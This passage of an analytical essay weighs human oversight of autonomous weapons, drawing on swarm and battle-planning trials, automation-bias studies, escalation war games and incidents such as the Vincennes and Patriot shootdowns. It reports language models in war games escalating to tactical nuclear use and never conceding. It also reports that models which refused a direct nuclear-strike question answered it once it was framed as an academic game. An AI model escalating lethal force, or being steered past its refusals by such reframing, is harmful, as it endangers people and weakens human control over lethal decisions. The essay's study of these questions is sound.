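In 2020, the US Army and DARPA reported on simulations in which soldiers had to make that decision. The programme, SESU, simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with a large number of highly autonomous drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots, which could recognise threats and deal with them on their own if the soldiers let them, but the soldiers often didn't. One of the experts told a conference that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site that covered the event on condition that it named no participants.

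The expert gave two reasons why this was harmful. Sending a picture of the target, then waiting for a person to look at it and give the order to fire, takes "an eternity at machine speed". It also needs a radio link good enough for pictures or video, which an enemy will try to jam. Others at the conference added that when people direct every move, the software can't use tactics they wouldn't have thought of.

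The expert concluded that "if we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose", which was a forecast rather than a measured result. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* says that units with more human involvement lost to units with less, but the Breaking Defense report it relies on doesn't say so. Neither account gives the number of soldiers, the number of runs or the results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a critic of autonomous weapons, thought the findings pointed to a slippery slope on which human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war".

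The larger problem is that the published findings measure only the drawbacks of interrupting. Suppose soldiers stopped the swarm 100 times, and 90 of those stops only caused a delay. If the other 10 kept a robot from firing at a farmer or a friendly unit, the interruptions may have been worthwhile overall. Without knowing what the robots were about to do, nobody can tell whether the soldiers were right to interrupt.

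People can supervise a large swarm if they give it missions rather than individual orders. DARPA's OFFSET programme tried this with mixed groups of small aircraft and ground robots in mock towns on US military training grounds. Adams, Hamell and Walker, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of one team's swarm commander during the last field exercise. The estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

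One commander managed 100 robots without dozens of operators, which solves the staffing problem for some tasks. This worked because the commander did not have to approve each robot's decisions individually. But a commander already overloaded with choosing missions has little attention left for one robot that has mistaken a civilian for a target.

### Battle plans in seconds

Staff officers usually have minutes or hours to produce a plan. In a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, software and military staff each proposed "courses of action", such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target.

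In the 2025 DASH-2 experiment, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about 8 seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. For example, it proposed using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

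The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each of 6,000 plans would need almost 17 hours to read them. In practice a commander needs only one good plan per problem, so the officer will look at a handful that the software ranks highest, and that ranking will determine which options a person sees.

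The software did much better in DASH-3, in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team tested their tools with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%.

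The comparison is uneven because it sets the best machine against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them about 20 pages to absorb. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a drifting warship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so that its software could process it.

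These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of what an experienced staff would do with a familiar problem. But they may resemble the first night of a war, when tired people face a situation they haven't trained for. Software probably has an advantage in that it doesn't forget facts it has in a usable form.

The experiment is less informative about the mistake with the clouds, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather. People introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A "viable and tactically valid" plan also isn't necessarily a lawful one. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes among the factors the tools considered, but not expected harm to civilians.

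The Air Force continued this work in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a further experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a new round of DASH. The Army develops its planning tool, COA-GPT, through regular experiments with soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

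If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, a commander can use the 18 minutes saved to check whether anyone lives beside the target, or she can attack 18 minutes sooner. Which she does depends on her orders and on what the enemy is doing.

### Does a person catch the machine's mistakes?

A human check is useful only if the person disagrees with the machine when the machine is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations about Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this with a simulated drone strike. Civilian participants saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol that marked it as showing an enemy or not. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it showed an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds.

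Participants reversed their decision in most of the cases in which the robot disagreed, even though its opinions were random. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices were right only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of the damage that drone strikes do to civilians and asked them to take the task seriously, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

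This is a strong form of automation bias, but the task made people unusually dependent on advice because they were guessing from a fading memory and could not look again. An operator with a live picture and half a minute could check the advice, but one who has glimpsed a shape on a screen and has 4 seconds to decide is in much the same position as the participants.

Experience with AI changes how far people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore move a soldier from too little trust to too much. The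 participants were again members of the public, so the size of the effect could differ in a trained air-defence crew.

These results give reason to question the aims of the military trials. Hefron wanted the X-62A to build trust in AI, and Henley presents the growing trust of the officers who took part in DASH-3 as a success. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point, which is sensible for planning, but the same attitude would be dangerous in somebody approving shots. Trust is worth building only to the extent that the machine is reliable, and a trial that measures rising trust without planting errors for people to find can't show whether they trust the machine too much.

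### Shooting in under a second

Other experiments leave out the machine and measure only how people judge when they have almost no time. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park, Judd and colleagues, 2002) used a simple video game in which a man appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet, and the player has to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the first version, players had 850 milliseconds to respond. The researchers then cut this to 630 milliseconds so that people would make more errors.

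With the shorter time limit, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. Under pressure, they relied on what they expected a dangerous person to look like. A soldier at a checkpoint may judge young men in local dress the same way.

Training helps people make these decisions. In a later study, *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers were faster and more accurate than other people in the same kind of game. Unlike the others, the officers were no readier to shoot Black men than white men, although race still affected how quickly they responded.

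A time of 630 milliseconds is far shorter than the 10 seconds allowed in the earlier examples, but the game requires only a very simple judgment. One man is in plain view with an object in his hand, and there are no bystanders to consider. The game doesn't show how much longer a harder judgment takes.

The results weaken one argument for always keeping a person in the loop. An operator with one second to decide either makes a biased guess or confirms whatever the software proposed. The experiments don't show that software would do better, because none of them compared people and software on the same scenes. Software trained on past shootings could learn the same bias and apply it faster.

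### Civilians, surrender and deception

These trials mostly leave out the most important decision in a mixed theatre, which is whether a person is a legitimate target. The pilots and racing drones had no civilians below them, and nobody could surrender to them. Holbrook and colleagues did ask people to separate enemies from civilians, but the targets were already marked with identifying symbols, which real civilians don't have.

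The opponents in these trials also mostly played fair. Bahnam and colleagues say that their drone relies heavily on the rectangular shape of the gates to locate itself. An enemy who knew this would put up false gates, which a race organiser has no reason to do. A high score on a course without such tricks is therefore an upper limit on how well the same software would perform in a war, and nobody knows how much worse it would do.

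An army could run the missing experiment by staging the same engagements in simulation with a person in, on and out of the loop. Some scenes would include a family leaving a cellar, a soldier raising his hands or a decoy. The army would count wrongful deaths as well as late responses in the score.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To distinguish reliably between an operator who wrongly kills someone in 1% of engagements and a machine that does so in 2%, the number of engagements needed for each is roughly

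n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The first bracket sets the usual standard of proof, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Software can run 2,300 simulated fights overnight, but people can't. The nine races against Schaepper and the five fights against Banger are far too few to measure errors this rare.

Surrender is even harder to study. If a soldier surrenders in one engagement out of 100, the researchers need about 230,000 engagements to observe 2,300 surrenders. They could include a surrender in every second scene, but participants would then be watching for it, unlike a gunner on his fortieth uneventful night.

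## War games and simulations of machines facing machines

Engineers can test how an automatic weapon responds to a missile, a decoy or a flock of birds, but testing how it responds to an enemy's automatic weapons is much harder because the enemy keeps its software secret. If both sides let machines return fire, each side's shots set off the other's, and the fighting can escalate without anyone deciding that it should.

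### How two defensive rules can start a battle

Suppose Blue and Red patrol a sea border with armed drones, and both fleets have orders to fire only if fired upon. Blue's software counts any armed drone that comes within 200 metres as an attacker. Red's software allows its drones to fire on any vessel that launched an attacker.

1. A gust blows a Red drone to within 190 metres of a Blue one.
2. Blue's software classifies this as an attack, and the Blue drone shoots the Red one down.
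3. Two nearby Red drones register the shot and destroy the Blue drone.
4. Four Blue drones return fire at those two.
5. Eight Red drones return fire. Some of them aim at the patrol boat that launched the Blue drones, which has twelve people on board.

If the steps are 2.5 seconds apart, the boat comes under fire ten seconds after the gust. An operator who needs ten seconds to decide would only then be ready to call off the drones. Both governments could say, with some justification, that their machines had acted only in self-defense.

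How strongly each side returns fire determines whether such an exchange grows. If Blue fires *a* shots for every shot it receives and Red fires *b*, each round of fire and counterfire multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. In the example, both ratios are 2, so the number of shots quadruples every round. If both were 0.5, a stray shot would lead on average to only one more shot before the exchange died out.

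Blue can't work out the result from its own ratio alone. If it chose a cautious 0.8 and ran its drones against copies of themselves, every exchange would fade, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But if Red's ratio is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows. EFF, an American digital-rights group, expects the interactions between rival militaries' systems to be "impossible to model", but anyone could simulate rules this simple if both governments published them. In practice, the governments would keep them secret, since an enemy who knew the 200-metre rule could exploit it.

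Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, which results from a malfunction, human error or poor control over one's forces, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line. The border battle has elements of both, since nobody intended the first shot, but Blue's officers deliberately chose the 200-metre rule without knowing how Red's drones would respond. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. People made most of the decisions in those cases, so the record is only a rough guide to what automatic forces would do.

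People sometimes break a cycle of retaliation by easing off and hoping the enemy notices. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary for the American think tank RAND, Burgess Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every opening might respond to a lull by attacking harder. He also describes how weapons could escalate a conflict without malfunctioning. NATO might send swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help push back an invasion of the Baltic states. Because Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same defences, Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could.

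### The flash crash of 2010

The best observed case of automatic systems driving each other to a result nobody wanted comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and at the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Most of the sudden fall reversed within about twenty minutes. US regulators traced the crash to a large automated order to sell futures contracts in a nervous market. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other. As prices fell, many firms switched their programs off, which left few buyers. Economists still dispute how much the large order contributed.

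An exchange's automatic safeguard then halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

In an article posted by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, Scharre warns of a "flash war" and notes that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have given stock markets. An exchange can stop every trader at once because they all trade on its computers, but no authority can switch off both sides' weapons, and nobody can undo the sinking of a patrol boat. Withdrawing is also more dangerous in a war, because a fleet that stops shooting may lose its ships, while a trading firm that stops when it doesn't understand what is happening loses only some business.

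The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. Prices can fall as fast as computers exchange messages, but drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. A battle between two patrols could therefore end before it spread.

Each side can also build its own circuit breaker, such as a rule that drones withdraw after ten shots until a person lets them resume. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on a tabletop game that supports such one-sided measures. CNAS and the Hoover Institution presented experts with a future crisis in the South China Sea, in which the United States and China both had large uncrewed fleets. Existing rules for avoiding collisions fitted these fleets badly. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed boat doesn't have.

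The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own machines even if China ignored them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the US would lose little by doing so, since it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. This conclusion is expert judgment rather than a measured effect, but the arithmetic partly supports it. If Blue cuts its ratio from 0.8 to 0.5 while Red's stays at 1.5, the product of the two falls from 1.2 to 0.75, and the exchange fades.

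### RAND's war game

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a war game to study whether decisions made at machine speed would make conflicts escalate just as fast. In the scenario, every side had autonomous weapons, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated East Asia.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published a turn-by-turn account of the game. Early on, Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Then China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which Japan lost an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to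 hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves also points to other causes. China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, which made the attacks look low-risk, and the Americans couldn't interpret a move that software had recommended. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which sounds more like a deliberate human decision than a fast automated one.

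RAND's researchers also compared mixes of people and machines, and judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are machines, as on the American and Japanese side. They judged it most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. But the safer arrangement put the American and Japanese side at a military disadvantage, because it left China to choose when to escalate.

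This was one game, and other players might have stopped at the cargo ship. The autonomous weapons were also imaginary, so the game shows how people expect such machines to behave and how they react to them, rather than what real software would do. RAND calls the study exploratory.

### Language models as national leaders

Later studies have used real software to make the decisions. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, plays a national leader or a team of advisers.

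Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with people in a war game. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts played through a simulated crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams planned what to do next. Each of three OpenAI models simulated such teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

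In the simulated games, the models chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, depending on the model. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more inclined to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

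Some teams of human experts heard that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, but this had no detectable effect on the rules they recommended. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. But if the rules would be the same whether or not the weapon was accurate, a commander's approval of them in advance is a weak safeguard.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Payne and Alloui-Cros pitted models against each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models mostly cooperated and so did badly against hostile opponents, while Google's models exploited opponents that cooperated.

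For the 2026 paper, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides used nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

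Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident replaced GPT-5.2's move. GPT-5.2 had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one of those games and a final nuclear warning in the other, so a more violent move was unlikely to be harmless.

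GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, and the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning during the games. The result therefore concerns leaders who are about to run out of chances to avoid defeat, rather than leaders who have five seconds to decide. The games with deadlines also involved different crises from those without, so Payne can't completely separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the crises.

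The design of the game may matter as much as the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one state, Red, had extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only in a third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference explains why their results were calmer than Payne's. If the objective leads to escalation, that is a concern for military use, because an army would normally give its software one.

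The wording of a prompt may also affect a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which only the language of the prompt varied. As the title indicates, the models were more cautious in Japanese. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's moves in a war game may therefore differ from the advice it would give in a real crisis.

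Newer models have since replaced those in Payne's study and may play differently. But his games show that software can reason at length about an opponent and still keep escalating, so giving machines more time wouldn't necessarily make them more restrained.

### Swarms against swarms

Games about opposing robot units are smaller in scale. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game for two experiments with remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. A Blue company fought a Red company. The researchers had to write the vehicles' abilities into the rules, so the experiments are more useful for exploring how commanders might use such vehicles than for predicting how two real swarms would fight.

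The Lanchester model of attrition can at least show how speed affects the chance of stopping a battle. If forces of A and B robots fight and each robot destroys enemies at rate k, the smaller force, B, is gone after

T = (1 / 2k) × ln[(A + B) / (A − B)].

For 100 robots against 80, T is about 1.1 / k.

| | Each robot destroys one enemy every 100 s | Each robot destroys one enemy every 10 s |
|---|---|---|
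| Smaller force gone after | 110 s | 11 s |
| Robots left after 10 s | 92 and 70 | 60 and 6 |

If both governments need ten seconds to order a halt, they save most of their robots in the slower battle, but in the faster one the weaker side has lost almost all of its robots by then.

### Do robot losses leave room to stop?

Losing 80 robots may still be much less dangerous than losing 80 people. Lin-Greenberg tested this with seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience. In a fictional crisis, an enemy missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned it was a drone, and three learned it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

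None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever they lost, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), a US Army colonel said "The gloves are off" on hearing of the deaths. The teams that lost a drone were often flippant about it.

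Real incidents fit this pattern. Lin-Greenberg writes that Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone."

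This restraint has limits. The enemy in Lin-Greenberg's games never hit back, and he expects restraint to weaken if drone losses mount. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States tolerated the loss of the cargo ship but not the later loss of the aircraft. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams also wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which could put pilots where there had been only machines.

Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But the game went on until people died in the scenario, which she recalls "really raised the temperature".

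The larger limit is that this restraint depends on a person reacting to the loss before the next shot. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to notice that nobody had died. In the border battle, the drones return fire within 2.5 seconds, too soon for the officers' indifference to a lost drone to affect the response. Programmers could build the same restraint into the drones' rules, for instance by having them withdraw when the enemy has destroyed only machines and return fire automatically only to protect people. Without such a rule, the speed of the exchange removes most of the benefit of robot losses being easier to bear.

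### Petrov's delay in 1983

A false alarm in September 1983 is the best-known example used to argue for putting a person between a machine's warning and the response. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker when his screen indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Rodriguez, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Scharre, recounts that protocol required Petrov to report the launch to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. He was right, because satellite sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

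Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had detected nothing. A program that passed on every satellite warning would have sent this one up the chain of command. Its designers could have added Petrov's two reasons as rules, but only if they had thought of them beforehand.

One case can't establish how reliable people are. Petrov could have made the right call even if officers in his position did so only 5% of the time. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. His delay looks wise because the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, it would have used up part of the little time the Soviet leadership had to respond.

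Petrov had minutes to decide, so his example is most relevant when people have minutes and waiting isn't fatal, as in most decisions to attack. It is of little use to a gun crew with five seconds to stop a missile.

People also cause accidents. Lin-Greenberg writes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission and nearly triggered American strikes on Cuba's air defences. President Kennedy held off, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

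## Automatic defences and hurried human approval since the 1980s

The US Navy brought its first automatic close-in guns into service in 1980, three years before Petrov's false alarm. Since then, navies and armies have let machines fire by themselves in several kinds of defence, mostly against missiles, rockets and shells. US policy exempts many of these defences from the special review that other autonomous weapons need. These defences have caused some well-documented deaths.

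### How three automatic defences work

The Phalanx gun is a warship's last defence against missiles. One radar searches for objects, another tracks those that look threatening, and a computer aims a six-barrelled gun that can fire 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar also follows the bullets, so the computer can correct its aim during the burst. In automatic mode, the system does all of this without human input. The gun is effective to about 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile flying at 300 m/s covers in five seconds.

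Phalanx fires at anything that moves within a set range of speeds on a course that could hit the ship, without checking whether the object is friendly. Its designers decided in advance that it would treat anything moving like an attacking missile as a missile, and they left the crew to keep the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft are close.

They also had to consider where the bullets would land. The ship's gun fires solid metal rounds, and those that miss usually fall into the sea. The version that guarded American bases in Iraq fires shells that self-destruct in the air, because those that miss would otherwise land on the surrounding town.

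These rules have not always prevented friendly fire. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the wreck as it fell. The second burst hit another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In 1991, USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The wreck and the cloud both met the conditions for a target, and the rules included no check for a ship behind them.

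Aegis, which entered service in 1983, protects a much larger area than Phalanx. Its radar can track more than 100 objects at once, and its computers match them with the ship's missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes four Aegis settings. Three require a person to act before a missile launches, though the computers do more of the preparation in some than in others. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system launches at anything that fits rules the crew has entered, unless somebody stops it. The rules can use speed, height, course and distance, so the crew decides beforehand how much evidence is enough to fire. Aegis usually gives people more time than Phalanx does, but its missiles can also reach airliner routes.

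Tank crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 200 m/s from a window 100 metres away arrives in half a second, which leaves a person almost no time to react. Once the crew has switched it on, a tank's active protection system works without any further decision from them. It detects the grenade by radar, calculates whether it will hit, and destroys it close to the vehicle with a burst of fragments or pellets.

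The Soviet Union fielded the first active protection system for tanks, Drozd, in the early 1980s. Its radar ignored objects moving faster or slower than typical anti-tank weapons, so that bullets wouldn't set it off. But the fragments it fired at incoming weapons could kill infantry walking beside the tank. A later Russian system, Arena, is dangerous to people within about 20 to 30 metres of the tank.

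Suppose one unstopped rocket in four kills a crew member, and one defensive burst in twenty kills a soldier outside. Over twenty rockets, a system that stops them all would save five people and kill one. The designers accepted this kind of trade-off, although the system does not protect the soldiers outside. Israel's Trophy, in service since 2009, reduces the danger by using a narrower burst and not firing at rockets that will miss. Commanders can also order their infantry to stay further back, but civilians nearby won't know to do so.

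Automatic defences are usually aimed at objects, but the fixed guns in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas are aimed at people. Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, reports that the guns had completed a trial run and could fire without a human decision. The cognitive scientist Colin Allen told him that everybody knows not to go there, but that the guns couldn't tell a child who strayed in from an adult. Whoever switches on such a gun has already decided that anyone inside the boundary is an enemy.

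### The Stark and the Vincennes

Leaving an automatic defence inactive can also be fatal. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby.

American captains in the Gulf therefore had a recent example of the danger of hesitating when, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and her crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

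Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported a military code and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards them. One operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he hadn't adjusted his equipment to follow the airliner as it moved away. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

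The crew seem to have labelled the airliner a fighter because they misread the code, and they would have done better to trust the computer more. The tapes don't support the version popularised by the writer P. W. Singer, in which the computer applied the label and the crew deferred to it.

The design of the system still contributed to the mistake. The large screens in the command room didn't show altitude, so somebody had to read successive heights from a small display and work out whether the plane was climbing or descending. The system had also changed the airliner's track number during the flight. Later analysts think it gave the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

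Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. That is 22 times the ten seconds assumed in the earlier examples, but he was in the middle of a gun battle. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat. Time was short, but a person could still have made the right decision. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

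Full automation would have saved the airliner if the crew had entered a rule against firing at any climbing aircraft with a civilian code. But if they had entered a rule to fire at any aircraft that ignored radio warnings and came within ten miles, the system would have shot it down and killed the same 290 people. The safest improvement would have been to automate more of the identify step, for instance with a large arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing, and leave the decision to fire to Rogers.

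### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries guarded troops and bases against ballistic missiles. Patriot can launch its interceptors automatically or require its crew to approve each launch.

In the first days of the 2003 Iraq War, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications links that could have given its crew more information about the surrounding airspace.

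The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed a missile was heading for them. The software had misclassified the Tornado, and the crew accepted the classification. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the two airmen, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the object had been a real missile.

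On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had registered a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre, the Army had told crews after the Tornado's loss not to let the system fire by itself, so they kept the launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

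A Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon on these losses reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The task force recommended more human oversight. It also noted that there had been many opportunities for error, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, while Patriot engaged only a handful of Iraqi missiles.

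A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each unit's radar observed one sortie in ten, and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000 observations. The expected number of false alarms would be

60 × 4,100 / 100,000 ≈ 2.5.

If the same units also detected nine real missiles, more than a fifth of the "missiles" on their screens would be friendly aircraft, even though the software identified each aircraft correctly 99.999% of the time. A crew that has learned to trust such accurate software will approve most of the shots at those friendly aircraft.

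More automation could have helped if it had checked the classification, for example by comparing each track with data from a second radar or with the planned routes of friendly aircraft. Automating the launch would only have removed the remaining chance for a person to object.

Human operators still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

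### The South African anti-aircraft gun

In October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of position during a South African army exercise and fired on soldiers beside it, killing nine. Anderson presents the accident as tragic proof that distinguishing enemies from others requires people to decide whether to fire.

The South African gun accident is poor evidence that automated weapons choose the wrong targets. South African press accounts of the military's inquiry say that a small pin sheared in the mechanism for switching the gun between hand and motor control. If so, the gun turned and fired in the wrong direction without classifying the soldiers at all, and a much simpler gun might have done the same.

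The burst reportedly lasted a fraction of a second, so a person with an override switch would have reacted far too late. The soldiers could have been saved by a steel stop that kept the barrels from turning towards them, a wider gap between the guns, or an automatic cut-off that disabled the trigger whenever the barrels left their permitted arc. The cut-off would have added automation, but only of a kind that can prevent shots, like Arkin's governor.

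### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

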